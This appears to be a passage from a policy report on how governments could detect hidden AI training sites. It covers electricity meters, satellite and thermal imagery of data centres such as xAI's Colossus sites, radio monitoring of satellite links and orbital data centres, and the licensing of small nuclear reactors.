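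The results support Wasil and colleagues' expectation that power readings would catch only large violations. Meters are more useful for estimating the maximum number of chips a site could be running, which could let investigators rule out many suspected sites with little effort.

The study used only total energy. A detailed record of power use over time might also help distinguish training from other work, because training repeats the same steps at regular intervals. Those steps can last seconds, so a utility meter that records every 15 minutes would average out the pattern. An inspector would need a much faster meter inside the site.

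### Sites that generate their own power

A data centre with its own generators and no grid connection leaves no utility bill or interval data. Koopmanschap and Barten regard this as a weakness of power monitoring at any scale, and they expect such sites to become more common under policies that encourage companies to generate their own power. The Harvard study left out sites that run on dedicated off-grid gas plants, so even the count of lawful data centres is incomplete.

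If a site generates its own power, its fuel supplier has the relevant records instead of the utility. One litre of diesel yields about 4 kWh of electricity, so a 38 MW site would burn about 230,000 litres a day, or roughly seven road tankers. A 4 MW site would need less than one tanker a day, which is much easier to overlook. Natural gas normally arrives by pipeline, and the pipeline company meters it. The site also has to buy turbines or engines, and their exhaust and heat can show up in images from above, as xAI's turbines did in Memphis.

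Some data centres take electricity directly from a neighbouring power station. Amazon, for example, bought a campus in Pennsylvania that is powered by the adjacent Susquehanna nuclear plant. This electricity may never pass through a local utility's meter, but the grid operator can measure how much less the plant delivers to the grid than it generates. A private reactor with no grid connection would create no such discrepancy, and it would not need daily fuel deliveries by tanker.

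## Satellite and aerial images

A data centre with its own gas turbines may have no electricity bill, but the turbines and most of the cooling equipment are outdoors. An analyst can count and measure this equipment in satellite or aerial images to estimate how much power the site can use and roughly how many chips it holds. The method works well for large sites whose approximate location is already public, but it is much weaker for finding small sites or sites that nobody has mentioned.

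### From cooling fans to chips

The research institute Epoch AI uses images to track the world's largest AI data centres. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a search usually starts with a news story, a permit or a company announcement. For example, its analysts read that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi. They searched images of the county for freshly cleared land, found a large patch, and recognised the buildings on it because they matched an Amazon data centre in Indiana. The analysts have also found data centres by accident, coming across Amazon and Microsoft sites that were new to them while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio.

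The European satellite Sentinel-2 provides free, frequent images with pixels 10 metres wide, which is enough detail to show when a developer cleared the land and put on the roofs. Counting cooling fans requires commercial images with pixels about 30 centimetres wide, in which a fan 5.5 metres wide spans about 18 pixels.

A modern AI data centre differs from a warehouse or factory in its combination of outdoor equipment. Cooling units, which are rectangular boxes with fans on top, sit on the roof or around the building. Backup generators usually stand in a row along a wall. A substation containing the site's main transformers is normally nearby. American substations are mostly open grey lots full of metal frames, but Chinese ones are often inside a building, so an analyst trained on American sites could miss them.

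Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment has to be roughly in proportion to the computers. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to work out how much heat a unit can remove, given its type, its floor area, and the number and width of its fans. Two formulas then give the power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

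facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the electricity the computers can use. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lights and power supplies. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of the site's total power to its IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies like Google and Amazon and 1.4 for most others.

One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres wide. The model estimates that together they can remove 210.5 MW of heat. A permit lists the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute, or about 212 MW by standard conversions, so the estimate was off by less than 1 per cent. With a peak PUE of 1.2, the building's IT power should be between 175 and 210 MW.

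Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the IT power of the whole site at 237 MW. Dividing this by the power per chip gives the number of chips. Analysts can't see the chips, so they infer the likely types from what Google owned when each part of the site opened. For Omaha, they infer a mix of four of Google's own chip designs, equivalent to about 199,000 H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation, these chips could perform about 7 × 10^26 operations in 100 days.

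A data center's computing power depends heavily on its chip type as well as its electrical power. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, has 1,037 MW of IT power, more than the 946 MW at xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis. But Colossus 2 has the computing power of 1.1 million H100s and New Carlisle only about 820,000, because the two companies use different chips. An analyst who knew nothing about a hidden project's suppliers could easily misjudge its computing power by this much.

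The power estimate can also be wrong. Judging by manufacturers' specifications, a unit's real cooling capacity could be up to twice as high or half as high as the model predicts. The model has been more accurate than that in practice. It was almost exactly right in the two cases where Epoch AI could obtain the true cooling capacity, and elsewhere it gave between 77 and 118 per cent of a reference figure, such as one based on the number of chips. But Epoch AI had adjusted the model to fit these reference figures, so they are not a fully independent test. Epoch AI more cautiously estimates that 80 per cent of its figures for IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which for Omaha means between about 170 and 330 MW.

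Misidentifying the cooling equipment can produce a much larger error. When Epoch AI first analysed Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin, it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 GW, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. The cooling model doesn't cover Amazon's standard data centres, because they have no obvious fans outside, even though one can house tens of thousands of AI chips.

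Other documents help catch such mistakes. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates of each building's power, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. These figures describe capacity, and average consumption is typically 60 to 80 per cent of that. Images of the equipment can't show how much of it is in use.

Epoch AI's database began in November 2025 with 13 American sites and about 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). It now covers 96 sites with a combined facility power of 19.6 GW. Epoch AI estimated its coverage on 3 December 2026 at 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent.

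The half missing from Epoch AI's data is not necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites, mostly American ones that opened in 2024 or later. It says that many data centres below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing. Satellites alone did not find the 46 per cent that is covered, since most of the searches began with something a person had written.

### Checking company announcements

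Images can also show whether a known project is as far along as its owner says. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, an imagery analyst examined two sites, including a 100 MW data centre that Khazna is building in Ajman, United Arab Emirates.

Khazna announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground. A Sentinel-2 image from the previous day supports this, showing a new perimeter and disturbed earth. On 21 April 2025 the company said the "steel structures" were complete. An image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations and large areas of bare ground to the east. The metal frame did not near completion until August.

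The analyst acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but the change in the opening date is less ambiguous. The company first said that the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025, but by April it expected to complete the initial phase in December 2026. Anyone who had followed the images would have doubted the first date well before it passed. A delay of more than a year matters to a government tracking a foreign project because it changes when a large training run could begin.

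Construction is also the best time to learn what a building will contain. Before the roof goes on, the foundations may show how the builders plan to arrange the rows of racks. Satellite companies keep archives, so an investigator who receives a tip about a finished building can look at pictures taken before it had a roof.

The second site was Colossus 1, xAI's first data centre in Memphis, where the analyst estimated power from the size of a substation. The local utility had published the capacities of two substations, 8 MW and 150 MW. A third, visible in images from October 2025, was about as large as the 150 MW one, which suggested a similar capacity. This matched the utility's announcement of another 150 MW for the site. Epoch AI's estimates from the cooling equipment ranged much more widely, from about 200 to 500 MW, around a published figure of 300 MW.

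The Federation of American Scientists concludes that satellite images are better for following construction than for finding data centres from scratch, because many large buildings look too generic. Cost is a barrier for outside researchers, who may pay from $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, but it should matter less to a government. One set of images of the Malaysian state of Johor would cost roughly $300,000 at the lowest price, though those images may not be detailed enough to count cooling fans. Examining all the buildings in the images would be harder than buying them.

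### Why small sites are hard to recognise

A computer could do some of that examination. In 2025, Joshua Clymer tested a classifier, a program that sorted images into data centres and other buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data centre in the sample above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

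This is the main evidence for the 10 MW limit, and it is weak. A program that could find half of all small sites would still miss four in a row one time in 16. The sample also contained no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real limit could be anywhere in that range. A 4 MW site, large enough for a training run of 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, falls inside it. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the figure rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

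A program that recognises every large data centre in a sample may still flag other buildings by mistake. If it wrongly flagged one building in 1,000, a search of a million buildings would produce 1,000 false alarms, and somebody would have to check each one.

Detection probably gets harder somewhere around 10 MW, because small data centres use the same cooling equipment as ordinary buildings.

| Facility power | Typical cooling equipment | Where else it is found in the United States |
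|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large water-cooled chiller plant | Cooling towers: 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 m², but 3% of smaller ones |
| 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes on the roof or beside the building | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and mid-size offices |
| 0.1 MW | A few ordinary outdoor air-conditioning units | Packaged units of this kind: 43% of all commercial buildings |

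A 10 MW data centre can fit into about 2,000 square metres. Cooling towers are rare on buildings that small, so their presence is suspicious. They usually make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW, so a 1 MW site tends to have chillers that would look normal on a hotel. At 0.1 MW, the whole data centre fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

The table describes typical designs, and cooling towers are not a reliable sign of size. For example, the huge buildings at Abilene use air-cooled chillers, each with 24 fans. An analyst can recognise Abilene by its long rows of chillers, far more than any hospital needs. Sites of a few megawatts may have neither cooling towers nor an unusual number of chillers.

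The limit is less useful with newer chips, which need less electricity for the same amount of training. A site using them could do as much training as a 10 MW site full of H100s while staying below the size that Clymer's program recognised.

Images reveal less about data centres of any size when they are in shared or underground buildings. If a data centre occupies part of a factory or office block, the cooling units and substation may serve several tenants, so an analyst can't tell how much of the capacity the computers use. An underground data centre is out of sight, although its heat still has to escape and its construction may have been visible. Koopmanschap and Barten think a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to hide, but that images and other methods together can't fully rule out even a site that large if its operator actively conceals it. They also stress that there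 is little research on deliberate concealment.

### Thermal images

An ordinary photograph shows that a site has cooling equipment, and a thermal image can show whether the equipment is running. Thermal cameras record infrared radiation, which warm surfaces give off more strongly than cool ones. The chillers and transformers warm up when the computers start up.

The British company SatVu sells thermal satellite images with a resolution of 3.5 metres. At that resolution, a cooling fan 5.5 metres wide covers about two pixels and a 2,000-square-metre building covers about 160. The images are detailed enough to show which parts of a site are warm, but not to count small fans.

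SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) advertises thermal images to investors as a way to tell when a data centre starts operating, often days or weeks before its owner announces it. SatVu had no working satellite at the time. Its main example, a picture of a Bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, came from HotSat-1, whose camera had since failed, according to Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2*. Its replacement, HotSat-2, went into orbit on 30 March 2026.

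*Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* reports SatVu's claim that a thermal image of the Rockdale mine clearly shows which parts were active and which were dormant. The claim is plausible because a large mine releases hundreds of megawatts of heat. The main limitation is that a thermal image, like an electricity meter, can't show whether the chips are mining Bitcoin, training a model or answering customers' questions.

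Estimating power from heat is also difficult, because sunlight warms roofs, wind cools them, and a chiller's temperature depends on its design as well as its load. Comparing images of the same site over time should be more reliable than estimating power from a single image. Thick cloud blocks thermal infrared as well as visible light, although SatVu describes its monitoring as working regardless of weather.

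### The gas turbines in Memphis

The best-documented use of thermal images at an AI data centre concerned air pollution. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, announced its Colossus 1 data centre in June 2024 and soon began installing gas turbines there to generate electricity. Residents were the first to notice the turbines. In August the Southern Environmental Law Center, a group of environmental lawyers, asked the county health department for any permits for them and learned that there were none, according to the center's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*.

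In January 2025 xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines. Lawyers then arranged a flight over the site and on 9 April published photographs showing 35. The mayor of Memphis replied that only 15 were running. Ordinary photographs could not settle the dispute, because idle and running turbines look much the same, but a second flight with a thermal camera showed heat coming from 33. The programmer Simon Willison cites *The Guardian* for that count.

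The Federation of American Scientists says that xAI already had permission for 15 temporary turbines in 2024, but this appears to be a mistake. The law centre is a party to the dispute, but The Independent's *NAACP files intent to sue Elon Musk's xAI company* also reported in June 2025 that the county was still considering the application. No air permit covered any of the turbines in April.

xAI's supporters said that it didn't need one. They relied on an exemption for temporary equipment that stays for no more than 364 days. The NAACP's *Elon Musk’s xAI threatened with lawsuit over air pollution* (2025) replied that officials had never identified an exemption that applied to turbines this large. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, gave notice on 17 June that it intended to sue. xAI removed the extra turbines, and on 2 July the health department approved the other 15 while accepting the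 argument about temporary equipment. A satellite image from October 2025 shows 12 turbines, within the permitted number.

By then xAI was doing the same across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where it had brought in turbines on trailers to power Colossus 2. In late January 2026, journalists flew a drone with a thermal camera over the site. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* reports that 15 of the 27 turbines were running without permits. Public records showed that the company had used 18 of the 27 since November.

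| Date of images | Site | Turbines present | Turbines running | Turbines with an air permit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Colossus 1, Memphis | 35 | 33 | None (application for 15) |
| October 2025 | Colossus 1, Memphis | 12 | Not measured | Up to 15 |
| January 2026 | Southaven, Mississippi | 27 | 15 | None (application for 41) |

A count of running turbines can also help an analyst estimate computing power. According to the NAACP's complaint, the 27 turbines have a combined capacity of at least 495 MW, or about 18 MW each. Fifteen turbines of average size would generate about 275 MW at full load, enough for some 210,000 H100s. The real figure could be lower if the turbines weren't at full load, or higher if the site also drew power from elsewhere.

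Satellites can detect turbine exhaust too, but less precisely. The law centre cites a study that used NASA data and found 3 per cent more nitrogen dioxide in the air after xAI arrived. A rise that small would be weak evidence of a data centre in a city that also has an oil refinery and a gas-fired power station.

Regulators disagreed about whether xAI's temporary gas turbines needed permits. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said in January 2026 that even portable turbines need them. Mississippi's environmental regulator maintained that state rules exempted turbines on trailers for up to 12 months because they were mobile. In March the state regulator approved a permit for 41 permanent turbines. By April the EPA had taken no action over the temporary ones, according to the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *xAI operated dozens of unpermitted gas turbines in vulnerable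 communities*.

The NAACP sued on 14 April under the Clean Air Act, which lets private citizens sue polluters, and in May it asked for an order to stop the turbines. In June the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the data centre's AI models are critical to defence and that the lawsuit threatens national security (Paddison, 2026, *Trump's Justice Department urges court to throw out pollution lawsuit*). Michael Gerrard, a law professor at Columbia, observed that the department was not disputing the allegations themselves.

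Judge Debra Brown let the government join the case but on 19 October refused to dismiss it. On 30 October she also rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*. xAI had argued that the turbines were mobile, that the NAACP had no standing to sue, and that such citizen lawsuits are unconstitutional. Brown held that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's federally approved air-quality plan. She has not decided whether xAI broke the law, and at the end of October she had not ruled on the request to stop the turbines. On 30 November the government asked for permission to appeal against her refusal to dismiss the case, according to Setty (2026) in *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*.

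xAI had announced Colossus, so nobody had to find it, but it still took about ten months to get an accurate count of its turbines. The count came from thermal images taken on flights by private groups. A government agency might need a warrant to take similar images.

The images have had different effects at the two sites. In Memphis, xAI removed 20 turbines within months of the thermal flight, under threat of a lawsuit. In Southaven, the number of turbines has risen from 27 to 69, according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026). The company said in August that it would replace the temporary turbines with a permitted power plant, which could take at least a year. Because the permanent turbines are late, Mississippi has let some of the temporary ones run another five months.

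## Radio monitoring and computing in orbit

A data centre on the ground normally moves its data through optical fibre, which gives off no radio signal, so its use of radio reveals little about whether anyone is training a model there. Radio monitoring is more useful for finding remote sites that depend on a satellite link, satellite terminals that operate without permission, and computers in orbit, which have to send their results down to the ground. Regulators and armed forces routinely locate transmitters, mostly to stop interference, but no government has said that it looks for AI projects this way.

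### Licences and filings

A satellite operator needs permission from a national regulator, which in the United States is the FCC. The application describes the orbits, the frequencies and the plan for avoiding debris. The operator's government also files the frequencies with the ITU, which publishes them so that other countries can object if they expect interference. The governments then negotiate, a process called coordination, and the ITU records the frequencies in a master register. Terminals on the ground need separate permission from the country they are in.

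An analyst can often read about a satellite in these filings years before it flies. But the filings describe radios rather than computers, and some describe satellites that nobody is operating. In July 2026 the ITU's 12-member Radio Regulations Board, which rules on disputes, ordered the Chinese entry BLMIT-1 removed from the register. According to the ITU's *Résumé des décisions de la 102ème réunion* (2026), staff had asked China to identify the satellite using the entry's frequencies and had received no answer after two reminders.

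### Locating a transmitter

A receiver with a directional antenna can measure the direction a signal comes from, and two such bearings cross at the transmitter. A more precise method compares the times at which the signal reaches different receivers. Radio waves travel at the speed of light, so:

path difference = speed of light × time difference

A radio signal travels 300 m in one microsecond, so if it reaches station A 20 microseconds before station B, the transmitter is 6 km closer to A. The points that fit that condition form a hyperbola. A third station gives a second hyperbola, and the transmitter is where the two cross. The stations' clocks have to agree closely, because an error of 0.1 microseconds changes the path difference by 30 m. The error in the final position can be several times larger if all the stations are on the same side of the transmitter.

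Ground stations work well for monitoring broadcast transmitters, which send in all directions. But a satellite terminal aims a narrow beam at the sky, so a receiver on the ground picks up only weak leakage from the terminal's sides and has to be fairly close to it.

Radio-sensing satellites can cover a whole country. HawkEye 360, an American company, flies its satellites in groups of three and locates a transmitter by comparing the times and frequencies at which they receive its signal. The frequencies differ slightly because each satellite is moving at a different speed relative to the transmitter. The resulting position is often uncertain by a kilometre or more, which is accurate enough to point a camera at an isolated site in a desert but not to pick out one building in a city. The satellites can also miss a narrow beam if none of them passes through it.

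Russia told the ITU that satellite monitoring had traced deliberate interference with its Yamal 402 satellite to Ukrainian territory. The ITU's Radio Regulations Board urged Ukraine to follow the rules and asked it to investigate. The ITU has no monitoring stations of its own, so one of the parties to such a dispute usually supplies the location of the interference.

### What encrypted traffic shows

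An agency that can't read a terminal's messages may still be able to learn where the terminal is, how much data it sends and when. The amount of data is a poor guide to computing power. Anthropic's 30,000 research agents, at the 100 tokens per second assumed earlier, would write 3 million tokens per second. At about four bytes per token, that is roughly 100 megabits per second, which a handful of ordinary satellite terminals could send. Most of that text would probably stay on site.

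A training run can generate even less traffic, because once the training data is on site, the chips need almost no outside communication until the run ends. A finished model with 450 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 900 gigabytes, and sending it at 100 megabits per second would take about 20 hours. One large upload after months of almost no traffic would interest an investigator, but many companies' backups would also attract that interest.

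The timing should be more revealing when several sites share one training run and exchange results at intervals. For a model with 10 billion parameters, each uncompressed exchange would be 20 gigabytes and take nearly half an hour at the same speed. Regular bursts of equal size between the same few sites would be a reasonable lead, though compression would make them much smaller.

### The Swarm satellites

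Swarm Technologies, an American start-up, wanted to connect sensors and other small devices through a network of 100 tiny satellites. It asked the FCC for an experimental licence to communicate with the first four, each a quarter of the size of a standard "cubesat", a cube 10 cm wide. The FCC refused because, according to Gizmodo, it considered the satellites too small for the US Space Surveillance Network to track routinely. Fortune (2018) reports that the refusal came weeks before the launch, and that an Indian rocket put all four into orbit anyway in January 2018.

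Swarm admitted the launch only after the FCC had discovered it. The agency didn't explain in its summary of the case how it found out, but it had a large advantage because it knew from Swarm's application which satellites to look for, and the rocket launch was public.

During the investigation, Swarm also identified several unauthorised radio tests between weather balloons and a ground station, as well as other tests of its equipment. The FCC apparently learned of these tests from the company rather than from radio monitoring. Brief, weak transmissions are hard to detect unless someone is already listening for them.

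In December 2018 Swarm settled the case by admitting that it had broken the law, paying $900,000 and accepting a five-year compliance plan. It also had to report to the FCC before each launch for three years. By then the FCC had already authorised another Swarm launch. The agency would have had much less information about a company that had never applied for a licence, although American licensing law would still have applied if that company had launched from abroad.

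### Starlink terminals in Iran

Iran has not authorised Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, but people have smuggled in an estimated 50,000 terminals, according to *Russia, Iran accuse Elon Musk's Starlink of violating international law* (Tirone, 2026). Protesters have used them to coordinate while the authorities blocked other communications.

Iran has struggled to find the terminals by itself. According to ITU's *Provision of Starlink satellite services*, the Board's record of the dispute, Iran explained that the terminals are small and portable and that the country is vast, with difficult terrain. Iran said it had no equipment that could locate all of them.

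An Iranian official has since claimed more success. In Tehran Times' *Iran develops countermeasures against Starlink*, he says that Iranian specialists have developed ways to identify terminals and that the authorities disrupted about 80 per cent of Starlink's data packets during unrest in December. The claimed disruption is weak evidence that Iran can identify terminals, because jamming a district doesn't require locating individual terminals.

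Starlink itself can locate terminals and switch them off remotely. The Board noted that the company had recently disabled more than 2,500 illegal terminals in one unnamed area. De Selding (2026) reported that illegal terminals in Uganda lost service within 24 hours.

Iran first brought its complaint to the Board in March 2023. The complaint mainly targeted Norway, which had filed the Starlink frequencies in question with the ITU. Norway replied that, according to the operator, checking the location of every terminal worldwide was not feasible. The Board answered that Norway and the operator had to act on the complaint even if Iran couldn't say where the terminals were.

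At its first meeting of 2026, the Board found that Norway had not complied with the radio rules. It also concluded that it had no authority to suspend Starlink's frequencies as a penalty. The United States, which has filed other frequencies for the system, argued that the Board was exceeding its mandate. In July the Board repeated its decisions, having received no reply from either country. It will raise the problem at the ITU's world conference in 2027.

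The Board could delete BLMIT-1 because China had not shown that a satellite was using the frequencies. It can't do the same to a working system whose government ignores a ruling. It can interpret the rules, name countries that break them and publish its findings, but it can't make a company switch a system off.

A government that suspects a hidden data centre is using a satellite link would probably learn more from the satellite operator's records than from a search with radio receivers. The operator knows where each terminal is and how much data it carries. Iran's experience suggests that this works only if the operator, or a government with power over it, is willing to help.

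### Data centres in orbit

On 25 November 2026 the FCC approved SpaceX's plan for Starmind, a system of up to a million computing satellites. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions* (2026) reports that this is the first American authorisation for a constellation of orbital data centres. SpaceX must operate one satellite by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035 and all of them by 2040. It also needs further approval of its debris plan before it can use orbits above 600 km. The company expects to begin launching as early as 2028, according to CBS News' *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites to build data centers*. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Receives Government Approval to Launch Space Data Centers* (2026) reports that Jeff Bezos's Blue Origin is still waiting for a decision on its own application.

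The computers flown in orbit so far are tiny. China launched 12 satellites of its Three-Body constellation in May 2025 and plans more than 2,000, each able to perform over 7 × 10^14 operations per second, according to *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026) from NSDPI, a national-security institute at the University of Virginia. China launched another satellite, Supercomputing-1, in September 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *FCC approves Elon Musk’s 1-million-satellite 'Starmind' orbital data center plan*. Google's first Suncatcher satellite followed in October with four AI chips and about 1 kW of solar power. Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space?* also reports that Google expects such systems to become economically feasible around 2035 if launches become much cheaper.

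| System | Status in December 2026 | Approximate computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Three-Body, first satellites | 12 launched | 8 H100s in total |
| Three-Body, full constellation | Planned | 1,400 H100s in total |
| Suncatcher M1 | Operating | 4 H100s |
| Starmind | Licensed, none launched | 180 H100s per satellite |

The Three-Body figures may be too high, because Chinese reports could be counting operations on numbers shorter than the 16-bit ones used for the H100. The Starmind figure assumes that a satellite's 120 kW of computing equipment roughly matches one Nvidia GB200 rack. The 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP would then need about 160 satellites, provided they worked together as well as racks in a building do.

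Radio monitoring may reveal less about these satellites than expected. TechRadar's *'This will be a great asset to America and the world'* explains that Starmind will communicate mainly by laser and that its FCC licence covers radio for backup links and emergency control. The ITU's radio rules don't apply to laser light, and a narrow beam between two satellites doesn't reach receivers on the ground. NSDPI also suggests that an operator could physically return the results of a training run to Earth, which would be slow but secure.

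The licence doesn't limit or record how much computing the satellites do. Lawyers writing on Mondaq question how far the FCC's authority extends beyond the use of radio. A reform package the agency adopted in 2026 will make operators share tracking data, according to Breaking Defense (2026). But Legal 500's *FCC’s Spectrum Abundance Report And Order* (2026) notes that the new licensing rules were not yet in force in early November. Tracking data would help other governments count the satellites, but not measure their computing power.

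### Estimating a satellite's computing power

A satellite's solar panels and radiators are much better evidence of its computing power, and it can't put either of them under a roof. Telescopes, radar and cameras on other satellites can measure large structures in orbit. No agency has described using such measurements to look for AI projects, but the calculation is simple. The panels set an upper limit on the power supply:

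solar power = panel area × 1,361 watts per square metre × efficiency

The middle number is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere. According to New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, a Starmind satellite will generate up to 250 kW. That takes 600 to 900 square metres of panels at 20 to 30 per cent efficiency. But the computers will use only 120 kW, so an analyst who assumed all the power went to them would overestimate the computing by a factor of two. Satellites also need power for their other equipment and for charging batteries, and panels lose output as they age.

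The radiators give a tighter estimate. There is no air or water in orbit to carry heat away, so a satellite has to radiate it:

heat = emissivity × 5.67 × 10^-8 × radiating area × temperature^4

Emissivity measures how well a surface radiates, and is about 0.9 for a good radiator. Temperature is in kelvins, which count from absolute zero. New Atlas reports that the radiators are double-sided with an area of 110 square metres, so their radiating surface should be about 220 square metres. At 50 °C, or 323 kelvins, they would emit about 122 kW, almost exactly the stated power of the computers.

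The close match is partly luck, because the analyst has to guess the temperature. At 20 °C the estimate would be 83 kW, and at 80 °C it would be 175 kW. The calculation also ignores heat that the radiators absorb from the Earth and the Sun. An infrared sensor could narrow the range by measuring the temperature, and could show whether the computers were running. The American Astronomical Society has complained that the satellites' waste heat will interfere with infrared telescopes, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Plan for 1 Million Satellites Could Waste Taxpayer Dollars* (2026).

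Other satellites can also have large panels and radiators. But a communications or radar satellite sends out much of its power as radio waves, while a computing satellite turns nearly all of its power into heat. Large radiators on a satellite that transmits very little would therefore be a good reason to suspect computing.

Satellites' orbits may also suggest whether they are training a model or running one. Satellites that train a model together need very fast links, and NSDPI expects them to fly as little as a few hundred metres apart. Google's design has 81 satellites within a radius of 1 km. Satellites scattered around the Earth are better suited to running separate copies of a finished model.

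Launch records would reveal a large project long before anyone measured a radiator. NSDPI describes a cost model based on a current Starlink satellite, which assumes 37 watts of power for each kilogram launched. At that ratio, a 250 kW satellite would weigh nearly 7 tonnes, and the 160 needed for the 10^26 run would weigh about 1,100 tonnes. SpaceX's Falcon 9 can carry about 17 tonnes to a low orbit, so the project would need more than 60 launches. Better designs could cut the weight by more than half, but the United States, Russia and China all have satellites that detect the heat of a rocket launch.

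Going into orbit would also be expensive for a covert project. The same model puts the five-year cost of a 1 GW data centre at $135.6 billion in orbit and $16.6 billion on the ground, excluding chips. China has little need to spend that much for more capacity, since NSDPI reports that the country uses only 20 to 30 per cent of its existing data-centre capacity on the ground.

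## Detecting unlicensed nuclear reactors

A data centre could run on its own nuclear reactor, without the utility bills or daily fuel deliveries that might reveal it. No covert reactor serving an AI project is publicly known, but AI companies are openly contracting for nuclear power, and some new reactor designs are small enough to serve a single site. TerraPower, a reactor company founded by Bill Gates, has agreements with Meta for several reactors to power its data centres, according to KIOS's *Wyoming celebrates 'nuclear renaissance' as feds approve license for a new reactor* (2026). Last Energy, a start-up, wants to place clusters of 20 MW reactors near AI data centres, according to The Vanguard USA's *Last Energy's Texas pilot reactor clears DOE safety analysis* (2026). One such reactor could run about 15,000 H100s, and two could supply the 10^26 FLOP run.

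### Who may license a reactor in the United States

A 1956 rule requires every commercial reactor, whatever its size, to have construction and operating licences from the NRC. The process is slow and public. In March 2026, TerraPower received permission to build its Wyoming plant after five years of studies and safety demonstrations, and it hopes to open the plant by 2031.

The Energy Department has a separate route for authorising test reactors. President Trump created its Reactor Pilot Program by executive order in May 2025. The programme aimed to have three reactors outside the national laboratories reach criticality, the point at which a nuclear chain reaction sustains itself, by 4 July 2026. According to The Vanguard USA, the department announced in July that a fourth reactor had reached criticality. Reactors in this programme don't count as unlicensed, even though they have no NRC licence,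 because the department has authorised them as demonstrations.

Some states dispute the extent of the department's authority. *Deep Fission "approval" is for a drawing, not a "milestone"*, published by the anti-nuclear campaign group Beyond Nuclear, quotes a warning from twelve attorneys general's offices that the department acted unlawfully in February 2026 when it exempted the programme's reactors from environmental review. An environmental review is also a public record of what a company plans to build, so outsiders have less information without one.

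On 30 December 2024, Texas, Utah and Last Energy sued the NRC over the 1956 rule. Mondaq's *Texas, Utah And Small Modular Reactor ("SMR") Developer Launch Lawsuit* (2025) explains that the case depended on the meaning of "utilization facility" in the Atomic Energy Act. The Act applies the term to equipment that uses enough nuclear material to matter for national defence, or uses it in a way that affects public health and safety. The plaintiffs argued that the smallest reactors do neither, since they use little material and could not release radioactivity even in the worst reasonable case. By April 2025, Louisiana, Florida, Arizona's legislature and two more start-ups, Valar Atomics and Deep Fission, had joined the lawsuit.

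A victory in the lawsuit against the NRC would have exempted Last Energy's 20 MW design from some licensing requirements. *NRC lawsuit could hand states power over advanced reactors* (Camacho, 2025) reports that states would probably have taken over supervising such reactors, an outcome many in the industry feared. Investigators might then have had to search dozens of state registers for a record that the NRC now keeps in one place.

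The court never decided the question. The judge paused the case in 2025 for settlement talks, and the states later filed to leave it. On 20 October 2026 Last Energy applied to the NRC for permission to build a reactor in Texas, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Nuclear Startup Suing The NRC Is Asking For A Permit* (2026). The three companies settled on 1 December. secwatch.observer's *Deep Fission, Last Energy, Valar settle NRC lawsuit* (2026), a summary of a company filing, says the dismissal was "with prejudice", which bars the plaintiffs from bringing the same claims again. The NRC conceded nothing and gave Deep Fission only a legally unenforceable promise of good-faith talks about a route to a licence. A small commercial reactor therefore still needs an NRC licence, although the settlement doesn't cover the commission's pending rewrite of its reactor rules.

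### What states must declare to the IAEA

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to declare their nuclear material and let the IAEA verify it, a system known as safeguards. Inspectors read operating records, put seals on containers, install cameras and check the balance of material:

unaccounted material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

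Malaysia's utility uses the same kind of calculation to find stolen electricity. It works only for uranium that someone has entered in the books.

Inspectors need to know about a reactor early enough to plan for it. Under the original rules, a state had to send the IAEA the design at least 180 days before nuclear material arrived, by which time the building could be nearly finished. In 1992 the IAEA began asking for the design as soon as a government decides to build a facility or authorises its construction. This duty is in Code 3.1 of the detailed arrangements attached to each state's safeguards agreement. For similar reasons, the European Commission expects AI developers to estimate a training run's FLOP before it begins.

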